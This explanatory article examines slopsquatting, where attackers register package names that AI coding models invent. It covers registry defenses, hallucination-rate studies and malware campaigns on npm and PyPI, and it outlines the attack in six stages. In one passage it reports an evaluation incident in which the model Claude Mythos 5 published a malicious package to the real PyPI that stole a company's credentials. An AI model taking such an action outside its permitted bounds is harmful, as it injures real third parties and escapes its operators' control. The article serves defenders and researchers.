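# How package registries can defend against attackers who register names invented by AI models

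## How does an invented package name become an attack?

AI coding models routinely recommend packages, which are bundles of reusable code that other programmers publish, but some of the names they recommend belong to no package. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found that they had invented 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned. An attacker can register an invented name, put malicious code behind it, and wait for users to follow the model's advice. This attack is called slopsquatting, a term that Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested to the programmer Andrew Nesbitt in April 2025. It combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", the older practice of registering a name close to that of a real package to catch typing or reading errors.

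### What an install command does

A package registry is a public service that stores software packages under unique names for people to install. Python programmers mostly use PyPI, the Python Package Index, and JavaScript programmers use npm, which GitHub owns. A package manager is a program on the user's machine that fetches a named package from a registry and installs it. Python programmers usually use pip or uv, and JavaScript programmers often use pnpm or the npm registry's package manager, which is also called npm.

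When a user types `npm install express`, the package manager looks up `express` in the registry, downloads it, reads the list of other packages it depends on, and fetches those too. In its advice on package managers, ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counted 68 packages installed from this one command. pip works in much the same way. Its documentation describes four stages, in which pip reads the request, resolves the dependencies, builds whatever needs building and installs the result.

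To install a package, a user has to supply only its name, not its publisher, web address or description. The registry holds exactly one package under that name, and the package manager installs it with no record of what the user expected to get. Safeguards such as npm's lockfile don't correct a wrong name. The lockfile records the exact version and checksum of everything npm installed, so that later installs fetch the same files. If the original name was wrong, later installs fetch the same wrong package.

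On both registries, whoever first publishes under a free name owns it. Under PyPI's *Name Retention* policy, a programmer who runs a project outside PyPI cannot claim its name there if a stranger has already published something else under that name, even if the project has become well known and the stranger's package has not. PyPI's maintainers never reassign a name against the wishes of an owner they can reach. Setting up a publishing workflow in advance does not reserve a PyPI name either, because PyPI creates the project only when somebody publishes to it.

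npm has similar rules for names without an owner's prefix. (Names of the form `@owner/name` are an exception, since only the owner may publish under the prefix.) npm's *Dispute Resolution* policy does not accept inactivity as a ground for taking over a name. It forbids people to publish a package merely to reserve its name, but npm does not search the registry for offenders. PyPI removes malware and empty packages when it learns of them. In practice, then, an attacker who claims a free name keeps it until somebody notices what the package does.

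### When the package's code runs

A malicious package does harm only when its code runs, which can happen at two points. The first is installation. An npm package can include `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall` scripts, and for years the npm program ran them automatically for every package it installed. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), version 12 of the program, released that July, runs a dependency's scripts only if the user has approved them. Older versions still run them without approval.

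pip's behaviour depends on the form in which the package arrives. If it is a wheel, a ready-made archive, pip only has to unpack it. If it is source code, pip has to build it first. For packages that contain a `setup.py` file, pip's documentation explains that pip calls this file to learn the package's name, version and dependencies, and calls it again to build the wheel. The publisher's code therefore runs on the user's machine before the installation has finished.

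Malicious code can also run later, when the user's program imports the package. Attackers prefer install scripts because they act sooner. GitHub notes that a script can steal credentials immediately, while code in the body of the package has to wait until someone uses it. For slopsquatting, the wait is probably short, because a model that recommends a package has usually also written the code that imports it, and the user wants to see that code work. Blocking install scripts helps users who install the package and then decide not to use it, but does little for those who run the program.

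### The attack in six stages

Churilov divides the attack into six stages, following the threat model in Spracklen and colleagues' *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). The account below uses `<invented-name>` for the hallucinated package name. Nobody can register this placeholder because neither registry allows angle brackets in a name.

1. The attacker puts many ordinary coding questions to one or more models and collects the package names in the answers that the registries do not hold. Churilov estimates the model fees for a sweep of some 200,000 answers at about $1,160.
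2. The attacker uploads a malicious package to PyPI or npm as `<invented-name>`. This takes an email address and costs nothing. Churilov writes that neither registry reviews first-time uploads, which is best read as review by a person, since npm does scan packages automatically.
3. A developer who has never heard of the attacker asks the same model, or a related one, for help with a similar task.
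4. The model's answer contains `pip install <invented-name>`, or a line of code that imports the package.
5. The developer runs the command, or a coding agent runs it on the developer's behalf. The package manager finds a package under that name and installs it. Before stage 2, the same command would have ended in an error message.
6. The malicious code runs, during installation or on import, with whatever access the developer has on that machine. Passwords and publishing keys are common targets.

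The attacker does not break into anything at any stage. The model provider, the registry and the victim's computer all work as designed. The attacker's one uncertainty is whether a model will repeat the name from stage 1 in somebody else's conversation at stage 4, and models repeat enough of their invented names to make this a reasonable bet. The later stages have also occurred at least in part, since Churilov found one hallucinated name that somebody had registered with malware within months of the test.

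Coding agents make stage 5 easier for the attacker. A developer who types the command may at least pause at an unfamiliar name. ENISA warns that when people delegate most of the coding to AI, the model may also choose the packages, and nobody may know why a given package is in the project.

### Why checking that the package exists is not enough

The usual advice, to look a package name up before installing it, protects people less than it seems to. If the registry returns "404", the web's code for a missing page, the model made the name up, but the install would have failed anyway. Once an attacker has registered the name, the lookup succeeds, so the package passes the check just when it has become dangerous. The check is mainly useful earlier, when a coding tool can look up every name and remove invented ones before they reach a file that somebody will install from months later.

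Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, measured how much a lookup misses. Their tool took the package names from a model's answers, looked them up on PyPI, and passed those that existed to a classifier, a small statistical model that judged whether the package looked genuine. The tool raised 179 flags, 89 of them for packages that didn't exist on PyPI. A lookup alone would have let the other 90 through because those packages did exist.

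Those 90 flags do not mean there were 90 attacks. Thirty-six of them concern a single name, `pil`, a long-dormant package that shares its name with the module programmers import from the image library Pillow. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up `pil` and three other flagged names and found that all four packages had gone years without a release, and that two were unrelated to the software a developer would have wanted. `tabula`, for example, formats text tables and was last released in 2012, whereas a model that recommends it for reading tables out of PDF files presumably means `tabula-py`. Because these packages are real, their names are not hallucinated in the strict sense, but they still show that the lookup cannot distinguish the intended library from a forgotten table formatter or from malware.

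The lookup also raises false alarms. The web framework Ember lets programmers import `@ember/service`, which has no entry of its own on npm because Ember ships it inside another package. The registry therefore returns a 404 even when a model writes this import correctly. When Schipper checked the 34 package names that coding agents had proposed on one computer during August 2026, the only missing one was Schipper's own unpublished tool. That is a tiny sample, but people learn to ignore a warning that appears mainly for harmless names.

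Once an attacker has registered the name, the remaining evidence is in the package's history. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) proposes looking for a recent registration, few releases and a sparse author record. In Raj and Sahu's classifier, the number of maintainers and whether the package links to a GitHub page together accounted for 82 percent of the weight. But an honest programmer's first package may look the same on the day it appears. The registry has more of this history than any user does, and it can act on it for all users at once.

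### Whose mistake each attack exploits

Slopsquatting exploits a model's error that a user or an agent then accepts, while typosquatting exploits a person's own typing or reading mistake. ENISA's example of typosquatting is `crossenv`, a malicious npm package whose name omits the hyphen in the popular `cross-env`. The two attacks can overlap because some names that models invent are one character away from a real package name.

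Dependency confusion exploits how a company configures its package managers. Many companies keep private packages in their own registry but let their package managers check the public one as well. If an internal package is at version 1.2.0 and an attacker publishes a package with the same name on npm as version 99.0.0, a badly configured package manager may install the attacker's package because its version number is higher. Nesbitt recounts that the security researcher Alex Birsan got into more than 35 companies this way and published the method in 2021. Nesbitt also suggests a hybrid attack, in which a model trained on leaked code recommends a company's private package name to its staff after an attacker has registered that name publicly. Nesbitt calls the idea speculative and knows of no documented case.

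In an account takeover, the attacker publishes malware through the stolen credentials or workflow of a legitimate package's maintainer, so even users who request the correct name receive it. This happened to `ua-parser-js`, a widely used npm package, when attackers seized the maintainer's account and added code to the package's install scripts.

These differences determine which defenses can work. Stronger logins make account takeover harder, but they don't stop a slopsquatter, who publishes a new package from their own account. Comparing new names with existing ones catches typosquatting. npm's *Threats and Mitigations* page says that npm can detect and block typosquats but cannot detect dependency confusion. This is probably because a registry has no list of the names companies use internally. Invented names are similarly hard to detect when they don't resemble any name already in the registry.

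### When a registry can act

A registry can interfere with a malicious package at five points, the earliest being when someone claims its name. PyPI's maintainers block certain names in advance for security reasons. npm rejects some names for being too close to existing ones. npm's *New package moniker rules* gives the example of an author who is refused the name `json-stream` and then publishes the same code under a personal prefix.

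When the publisher then uploads a file, the registry can require proof of who is publishing and of which source code and build process produced the package, but a slopsquatter can supply genuine proof of both.

Between upload and release, the registry can scan the file or hold it back. Since May 2026, npm has also let maintainers keep new versions in a queue until one of them approves the release with a second login step. This protects maintainers whose publishing key has leaked, but it doesn't stop slopsquatting, because the attacker is the maintainer who approves the release.

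When a user requests the package, the registry can supply its release date, so that the package manager can refuse anything too new. The registry can also withhold a suspicious file. Nesbitt points out that a registry's log of failed requests reveals which missing packages people are trying to install, and so which invented names an attacker would most like to register. The registry could use the log to block those names. Some people call such logs "toxic waste" because anyone who stole one would have a list of names worth registering.

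The registry's last opportunity to intervene comes when it removes the malware. It must also decide what to do with the name, because models keep recommending names long after the packages are gone. npm often replaces the malware with a security placeholder, an empty package that npm controls. Thirteen of the npm names that Churilov's models suggested were placeholders, so users who followed the advice would have installed something harmless. If npm had freed those names, another attacker could have claimed them and reached users through the models' existing recommendations.

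## Which names do models invent, and how predictable are they?

A registry can block a hallucinated package name in advance only if it knows the name. A blocklist would be practical if models invented few names, repeated them often and mostly invented the same ones. The best evidence comes from two studies, one in 2024 and one in 2026, that put the same programming questions to different generations of models.

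### The 2024 study

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 for *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Three were OpenAI's commercial GPT models, and the other 13 were models anyone can download, such as CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder.

Half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For the rest, the researchers had a model turn the descriptions of the 5,000 most downloaded packages on each registry into coding tasks, one per package. In all, the 16 models wrote 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code.

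The researchers collected package names in three ways. They read any install commands, which appeared in 7 percent of the output. They gave each piece of code back to the model that had written it and asked which packages the code needed. They also asked the model which packages would help with the original question. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the full lists of PyPI and npm packages of January 10, 2024.

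The models mentioned packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of those mentions (19.7 percent) were of packages that did not exist. These invented packages had 205,474 distinct names. The commercial models invented 5.2 percent of the packages they mentioned, and the open models invented 21.7 percent. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 percent. The lowest rate among the open models was 13.63 percent.

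Measured rates of invented names depend heavily on the method. The security researcher Bar Lanyado had earlier measured 24.2 percent for GPT-3.5 and 22.2 percent for GPT-4, whereas Spracklen and colleagues measured 5.76 and 4.05 percent. A rate is therefore more useful for comparing models within one study than as a fixed property of a model.

To find out whether the invented names were random errors, the researchers took 500 questions that had produced one and asked each question ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43 percent of cases and never came back in 39 percent. Only 18 percent fell in between, so asking a question a few more times is enough to tell persistent inventions from accidental ones.

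The 43 percent figure may overstate how often a victim would get the same invented name. In the main experiment, the questions that asked for package lists ran at a temperature of 0.01. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and near zero the model gives almost the same answer every time. If the repeat test used this setting, the low temperature caused some of the repetition. The test also repeated each question word for word, whereas a victim would phrase the question differently from the attacker.

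### The 2026 replication

Churilov's study, which supplied the rates at the start of the previous section, put almost exactly the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. Churilov collected 199,840 answers, one per question from each model, and measured both the share of package mentions that are invented, as the 2024 study did, and the share of answers that contain at least one invented name.

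| Model | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | All mentions | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst by mentions and best by answers because it refused, or returned no usable code, on 31.5 percent of the questions, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package.

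The best model of 2026 invents package names about as often as the best model of 2024. Open models have changed much more. DeepSeek V3.2, the only downloadable model in the group, now invents names at a rate within the range of the commercial models.

The number of distinct invented names fell much further, from 205,474 to 2,282, but much of that drop comes from the method. Churilov extracted names from install commands and import statements instead of asking the models for lists of packages. Judging from the published rates, the five models mentioned packages about 144,000 times, compared with 2.23 million times in 2024. With fewer mentions, rare invented names have fewer chances to appear.

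Every model invented package names more often in Python than in JavaScript, which reverses the 2024 result (15.8 percent for Python and 21.3 percent for JavaScript). Churilov suggests that Python's inconsistent naming conventions give models more ways to produce a plausible wrong name. Part of the gap may also come from remaining counting errors, because Python packages often have a different name in code than on the registry.

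### What Churilov corrected in November 2026

The figures above come from the fourth version of Churilov's paper. Earlier versions, including one for a workshop, gave rates of 4.62 to 6.10 percent and a larger set of names common to all five models. The fourth version replaces all of these numbers.

One problem was that Churilov had checked names against package lists older than the models' answers, so packages published in between counted as invented. For the new version, Churilov queried the live registries on November 7 and 8, 2026, using two methods per registry and two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as absent only if no check found it. Churilov also compared each package's creation date with the date of the answer, so that names registered after the model suggested them still counted as invented.

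Import names caused the larger problem. A Python programmer installs `Pillow` but writes `import PIL`. The earlier versions treated the word after `import` as a package name, so they counted correct code as an error whenever no package had that name. The new version uses a table of about 1,157 known import names to match each one to its package. It still counts a name as invented if the model ever used it in an install command, because the package manager would look for exactly that name.

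Together the corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, dropped from 1,394 invented mentions to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions Churilov removed, 189 were import names and 51 were packages that already existed. Most of the rest were strings that no registry would accept as a name.

The 2024 rates may contain a similar error. Python's built-in modules, such as `os` and `json`, need no installation and have no entry on PyPI. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that counting these modules as inventions raised Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points in their tests. Churilov checked for this and found no built-in modules among the candidates. Spracklen and colleagues counted any name missing from the registry lists as invented, so their Python rates may be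 somewhat too high.

### How the names are formed

The usual way to sort invented names is by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one name into another. Spracklen and colleagues measured the distance from each of 76,489 invented Python names to the nearest real package.

| Edit distance to the nearest real package | Share of invented Python names | Typical kind of name |
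|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 13.4% | Near-miss, such as a changed letter or hyphen |
| 3 to 5 | 37.9% | Variation or blend that shares a root word with a real name |
| 6 or more | 48.6% | Largely new invention |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, because the researchers compared spellings and did not trace where each name came from. When a model joins two long real names, the result is spelled very differently from both, so the table counts it as a new invention. A short invented name may resemble the name of an unrelated package by chance. Nesbitt's *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) applies the 38 percent share to all 205,474 names, but that share describes only the Python ones.

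Of the invented Python names, 8.7 percent belong to real packages on npm, so the model had the right name for the wrong language. Eight other registries together accounted for only 0.8 percent. Deleted packages are a negligible source of invented names. The models suggested just 133 of the 12,871 packages found to have disappeared from PyPI.

Import names become dangerous when a model puts one into an install command. Neither study gives the share of invented names that arise this way. Churilov suspects this confusion is one reason different models make the same mistake, because tutorials and forum posts often call a package by its import name or a nickname, and all the providers train on much the same public text.

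Models may also invent names by adding plausible endings to real prefixes. Many npm projects publish packages under their own prefix, such as `@opentelemetry`, which holds 170 packages. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loads `@opentelemetry/auto`, which does not exist. Only the prefix's owner could register this name.

Churilov found 104 names that every model invents, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm, and 54 of them are a single edit away from a registered package. The 2024 study used a distance of two edits, but Churilov did not, because the registries now hold so many names (about 857,000 on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm) that 81 of the 104 are within two edits of a registered package. Even so, a rule that compares new names with existing ones should work better against these shared names than the 2024 table suggests.

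### Smaller models that people run themselves

Djire and colleagues tested smaller open models of the kind many developers run on their own machines, which Churilov's results do not cover. They asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. The share of invented packages ranged from 16.1 percent for Mistral 7B to 47.9 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

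Larger models in each family invented names less often. The rate for Google's Gemma 3 fell from 38.2 percent at 1 billion parameters to 18.4 percent at 4 billion. Long answers inflate these rates, because a model that lists a dozen packages for one task tends to invent several of them. Counting every question equally lowers the Qwen model's rate to 30.0 percent.

Several of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers asked for lists of packages, which produces more names than asking for code. The gap between these results and Churilov's 3.6 to 5.0 percent is therefore partly due to method. It is still wide enough that a blocklist based only on the leading commercial models would probably miss many of the names that users of small models see.

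### When the question itself names a missing package

Sometimes the invented name comes from the user, who may have found it in a faulty tutorial or in another model's answer. A careful assistant would reply that the package does not exist, but most models go along with the request.

Djire and colleagues told eight models to install and use packages whose names other models had invented. Between 47 and 93 percent of the packages in the answers did not exist, depending on the model and the language. For Mistral 7B, the best of the eight on ordinary questions, the rate rose to between 47 and 77 percent.

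Larger models use missing packages only somewhat less often. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on requests that nobody could fulfil, including requests to use missing packages. The models wrote code that used the missing package in 94 percent of cases for npm, 87 percent for Rust and 63 percent for PyPI. For the five largest models, the rates were still 87 percent for npm and 50 percent for PyPI. Answers that warned the package might not exist but used it anyway counted as failures. The npm result rests on only twelve different requests, so the exact percentage means little, but on each of ten requests, at least 16 of the 17 models failed.

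When a request contained a misspelled version of a real package name, the same models avoided the mistake 86 percent of the time, usually by using the correct package. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models catch requests that look wrong but accept those that look ordinary.

Models do much better on routine tasks. In Raj and Sahu's tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model still had a flagged package in its code after one retry on 0 to 10 percent of routine tasks, compared with 40 to 73 percent of tasks written to provoke invented names. They passed 85 of the failed tasks to a larger model from the same family, and it failed on 71. These figures include cases where their classifier flagged a real package as suspicious.

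### Could a registry list the names?

Churilov's data suggest that reserving a short list of names would be worthwhile. The 104 names that all five models invented are less than 5 percent of the 2,282 distinct names, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42 percent. Another 128 names came from exactly four of the five models. A registry that reserved a few hundred names could therefore have made a large share of these mentions harmless, at least for these questions and these models. It would not need to reserve all 104 of the names shared by every model, because four of the npm names use a prefix that the Ember project owns and existing registry rules block some others.

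The remaining names are much harder to list because the models differ. Churilov measured the overlap between two models as the number of names both invented divided by the number at least one invented. The average over all pairs was 0.22, and the highest was 0.34, for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which shared 344 names out of 1,005. In a 2024 test that included several versions of the same model families, 81 percent of the distinct names each came from only one model. A list from one model is therefore a poor guide to the names another will invent. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, produced only 605 of the 2,282 names.

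A list of invented names also depends on the questions used to produce it. In Churilov's data, models invented names about twice as often on tasks that a model had written from package descriptions as on Stack Overflow questions. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) describes HFuzzer, a tool by Zhao and colleagues that automatically generates varied coding tasks and found more distinct invented names than an earlier tool of this kind. An attacker who asks different questions than the registry did will find names that the registry missed.

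Cost is a smaller obstacle, since a registry could afford a sweep like Churilov's for each major new model. It is less clear how long the resulting list would stay useful. Churilov does not compare the 2026 names with those of 2024, so these studies don't show whether newer models invent the same names as older ones. If most names recur, a registry can build up a list over the years; otherwise it has to start again with each generation of models.

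### What the studies leave unmeasured

Neither study tested coding agents that can search the web or query a registry before they install something. Churilov notes that such a search could eliminate invented names. When Djire and colleagues gave small models descriptions of five relevant real packages with each question, the average rate of invented names fell from 29.7 to 18.1 percent, but the rate for JavaScript rose in seven of the eight models. Agents built on stronger models may do much better. None of Schipper's 34 names from coding agents were invented, but even if the true rate were 4 percent, a sample that small would contain no invented names about a quarter of the time.

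The questions also date from 2023 or earlier and have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates look too low. In the 2024 study, every model invented more Python packages when asked about something that had become popular in the past year. Nobody has repeated that comparison with packages from 2026. The five models in Churilov's study now have successors, whose rates could be higher or lower.

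Churilov's count also misses some invented names because it covers `pip install` and `npm install` but not uv, pnpm or files that list a project's requirements.

For a registry, the most important gap in the research is how often people try to install the packages that models invent. The studies count the names models write, but a name that appears in many answers may still lead to few install attempts if users notice the error or never run the code. PyPI and npm could measure this from their logs of failed requests.

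## Do attackers register these names?

Attackers have published malware under names that models suggest, although outsiders can seldom prove that an attacker got a name from a model. The most systematic evidence comes from Churilov, who looked up 2,282 invented names about six months after five models had produced them and found that somebody had registered 25. Anyone can register an invented name and wait for downloads, as researchers have done with harmless packages, but only the registries can see how often people request packages that do not exist.

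### Two tests with harmless packages

In early 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called `huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face has a command-line tool, but users install it with `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. Nobody had registered `huggingface-cli` on PyPI, so Lanyado uploaded an empty package under that name. Durnas reports in *What is Slopsquatting?* that the package received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into the instructions for one of its public code repositories.

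In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, the company that published Durnas's article, registered the npm name `react-codeshift`, a blend of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. The name first appeared in a single change to a repository, which added 47 model-written agent skills, files of instructions that a coding agent loads and follows in later tasks. Nobody appears to have planted it on purpose. Other programmers copied the repository, and by the time Eriksen noticed the name, it had reached 237 repositories and somebody had translated the instructions into Japanese.

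After Eriksen registered the name, the package received a couple of downloads a day. Durnas attributes them to agents that follow the skills and run `npx`, an npm command that downloads a package and runs its program. Blocking install scripts would not protect these users, because `npx` would still run the program.

An invented name can also remain in an agent skill after the model that invented it is no longer used. Even if newer models never invented `react-codeshift`, an agent built on one of them would still read the name in the skill and try to install it. A registry therefore cannot rely on better models to make old invented names harmless.

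### What the download counts show

A registry's download count records how often a package file was requested, but not how many people requested it or whether the code ran. Mirrors (servers that keep a copy of a registry) fetch new packages automatically. Security companies download packages to scan them, and a build server may download the same package every time it rebuilds a project.

An accident in 2026 showed how quickly machines pick up a new package. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the model Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions for a made-up company's new developers. The instructions listed a Python package that did not exist. The model had been wrongly told in its prompt that it had no internet access, and it published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI. It ran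 without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public products.

PyPI's security systems removed the package after roughly an hour. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs PyPI packages to scan them for malware, and the package stole that company's credentials. Few of the 15 systems could have belonged to developers who wanted the package, since its name came from a fictional document. Any new package is likely to get some downloads of this kind, whatever its name.

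Durnas calls Lanyado's 30,000 downloads authentic without explaining how Lanyado distinguished people's downloads from automated ones. Alibaba's instructions are better evidence, because they show that an organisation adopted the wrong name and passed it on to its own users. Automated scanning could account for all of the downloads of `react-codeshift`, but not for the 237 repositories with instructions for agents to use it. Both tests show that invented names reach places where people and agents would act on them, but neither gives a reliable number of victims.

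### PhantomRaven, August to October 2025

PhantomRaven, which Koi Security (2025) discovered on npm in October 2025, was the first large malicious campaign that researchers linked to slopsquatting. The attacker had published 126 packages since August from free email accounts with numbered addresses. The packages stole npm publishing keys, GitHub credentials and the passwords of automated build systems.

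npm removed 21 of the packages in August, but the attacker uploaded another 80 in September and October. When Koi published its report on October 29, at least 80 packages were still available, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* (2025). The oldest of the later uploads could have been on npm for about eight weeks. The magazine put the total at 86,434 downloads, or just under 700 per package, and this figure includes whatever mirrors and scanners fetched.

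The packages the attacker uploaded contained little more than a "hello world" program. However, each listed a dependency by web address instead of by name, so npm fetched it from the attacker's server. The dependency contained a `preinstall` script, so the theft began during installation. npm's website showed the uploaded packages as having no dependencies, and a scanner that examined only the uploaded file would have found nothing malicious. Version 12 of the npm program would have blocked the script by default.

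Koi Security says the PhantomRaven attacker registered package names that AI had hallucinated. One example is `unused-imports`. The real package is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, an add-on for ESLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes. Koi argues that an AI assistant might suggest the shorter name, but it does not report asking any model. Koi also found projects that listed PhantomRaven packages as dependencies. This is good evidence that real developers used the packages, but Koi gives no evidence for its claim that AI recommendations led developers to them.

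The short names may also come from configuration files. ESLint lets programmers leave out the `eslint-plugin-` prefix in these files, so `unused-imports` is correct there. Babel, a program that converts JavaScript into older forms of the language, has a similar rule, and several PhantomRaven names are those of Babel add-ons without their prefix. A person or a model could easily copy such a name from a configuration file into an install command, a mistake similar to confusing Python's import names with its package names. An attacker could find these names by reading configuration files, without asking a model.

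Other names in the campaign look like companies' internal package names, which points to dependency confusion. Eighteen of the names on Koi's list have an owner's prefix, and many of these prefixes resemble the names of companies or open-source projects. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* traces one package through several releases, and the attacker numbered the last one 99.0.0, a high version number typical of dependency confusion. Slopsquatting therefore probably explains at most some of the 126 names.

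Durnas is more cautious than Koi, writing that Aikido sees malware whose names fit the pattern of slopsquatting but cannot prove what the attackers intended. In early February 2026, three months after Koi's report, `unused-imports` still received 233 downloads a week. Durnas suggests that some people were following AI advice, some had the package among their dependencies, and others had found it in outdated documentation. npm has since put a security placeholder under the name.

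The attacker seems to have continued after Koi's report. A March 2026 record in OSV (2026), a database of malicious packages, cites both that report and a later article about PhantomRaven's return.

### The wave of August 2026

OpenSourceMalware, which catalogues malicious software packages, gives a first-hand account of a much faster campaign in *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*. It found that an attacker had published more than 700 npm packages within 48 hours, and it eventually tracked 788. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, dates the campaign to August 4 to 6.

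Other companies counted the packages differently. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) gives 846 components. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) lists 789 distinct packages and 865 package files, all from August 5. The figures of 846 and 865 are probably compatible with the smaller ones if they include several versions of some packages.

The packages posed as small software kits for tasks such as mobile payments. Their instructions told developers to load them with `require()`, JavaScript's command for importing a package, and running that line started the attack. The code then downloaded a program that could steal data and give the attacker remote control of a Windows, Mac or Linux computer. OpenSourceMalware reports that the packages had no install scripts, but Sonatype and Socket write that the code could run during installation or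 on import. Loupia links the attacker's use of import to npm's recent restrictions on install scripts.

According to Sonatype, the packages were difficult to remove because the attacker created many npm accounts with random-looking names and published only a few packages from each, so npm could not stop the campaign by closing one account. The code also varied slightly from package to package. Neither Sonatype nor OpenSourceMalware reports when npm removed the packages or how many people installed them, so the harm they did is unknown.

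The evidence that models supplied the names is weak. OpenSourceMalware used the term "AI slopsquatting" in its headline, but in the report it described the names as either slopsquatted or randomly generated, and it did not test whether any model suggests them. The Hacker News (2026) quoted this guess, and Loupia's French headline stated as fact that nearly 800 malicious npm packages exploit AI hallucinations. Sonatype examined the same campaign and did not mention AI. It found that the attacker had combined terms such as `bigops` and `bnpl` with other words, and that many packages had version numbers beginning with 35.

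Dependency confusion fits these details better. "BNPL" stands for "buy now, pay later", and one of Sonatype's example names contains the name of Dolyame, a Russian service of this type. The Mac version of the malware contained addresses at two Russian financial companies. One address begins with "nexus", the name of a widely used product for running a private package registry. OpenSourceMalware could not determine whether the malware used these addresses as decoys or to check its connection. It suspected that the campaign grew out of Moika, an earlier wave of more than 250 npm packages in April and May 2026, which The Hacker News describes as dependency confusion.

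If the attacker was after the internal package names of Russian payment companies, a list of names that models invent would not have stopped the campaign. The campaign is better evidence that one attacker can register hundreds of names in two days, and an attacker with a list of hallucinated names could do that just as easily.

### Did the August packages get past npm's new scanner?

On July 28, 2026, a week before the wave, GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced that npm would scan new packages before anyone could install them, usually delaying them by about five minutes. GitHub did not say on which day the scans would begin, so although the timing suggests that the scanner failed almost immediately, it may not have been running yet.

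OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* points out this gap and notes that a GitHub engineer wrote in April 2026 that npm already scanned every package version. Under that earlier system, a person confirmed each detection before npm acted. npm was therefore already scanning uploads in some form when the August packages became available. It is not established whether they also passed the new check, which was supposed to run before release.

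By September the new scanner was missing some malware. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (2026) reports that Eriksen found four newly published packages with exactly the same malicious file that attackers had used on npm in May. The scanner could plausibly have missed the August packages too, especially since their code varied from one to the next. But if it was already running in August, it may have blocked many others from the same campaign, because outsiders see only the packages that get through.

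### How often somebody registers an invented name

Individual cases cannot show how often attackers register invented names, because researchers only write about the cases they notice. Churilov instead started from the invented names, which was possible partly because of a mistake. On April 29, 2026, Churilov privately sent the names that all five models had invented to PyPI's security team and to Socket, which scans packages for malware. The next day the list accidentally ended up in the study's public code repository, where it stayed until November 7. Earlier versions of the paper also printed some of the names. The other invented names never became public.

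To test whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them, Churilov compared 104 published names with 2,178 unpublished ones. Churilov wrote down the groups and the main test before checking any registry, which prevents choosing a comparison after seeing the results. But the dates on this plan come from Churilov's own computer, so readers have to trust them.

By November 7, somebody had registered 1 of the 104 published names (1.0 percent) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1 percent). For the main test, Churilov matched published names with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, taking into account each name's length and how often it came up. None of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with 2 of the 101 unpublished ones.

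The study was too small to show that publication has no effect. If publication had doubled the registration rate from 1 percent to 2 percent, a group of 87 names would still contain no registrations about 17 percent of the time. Churilov calculates that the test had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if publication raised the rate from 1 percent to about 10.5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from a registration rate 6.9 percentage points lower among published names to one 2.5 points higher, an increase that would more than triple a rate of 1 percent.

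The accident was also less likely to have an effect because few people may have seen the list, whose archived copy had only 20 downloads. In addition, PyPI told Churilov that its existing rules left only 41 of the more than 100 PyPI names on the list open to registration. The results make a rush to register published names unlikely, but they don't show that a registry could safely publish a list of names it has left open.

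Churilov classified the 25 registrations mostly from the registries' own records, without running any of the packages.

| What somebody registered | Number of names |
|---|---|
| Package with files whose contents Churilov did not inspect | 22 |
| npm package with a malware record, now a security placeholder | 1 |
| Empty package whose publisher describes it as a name reservation | 1 |
| Empty package under a name that Churilov's paper had printed | 1 |

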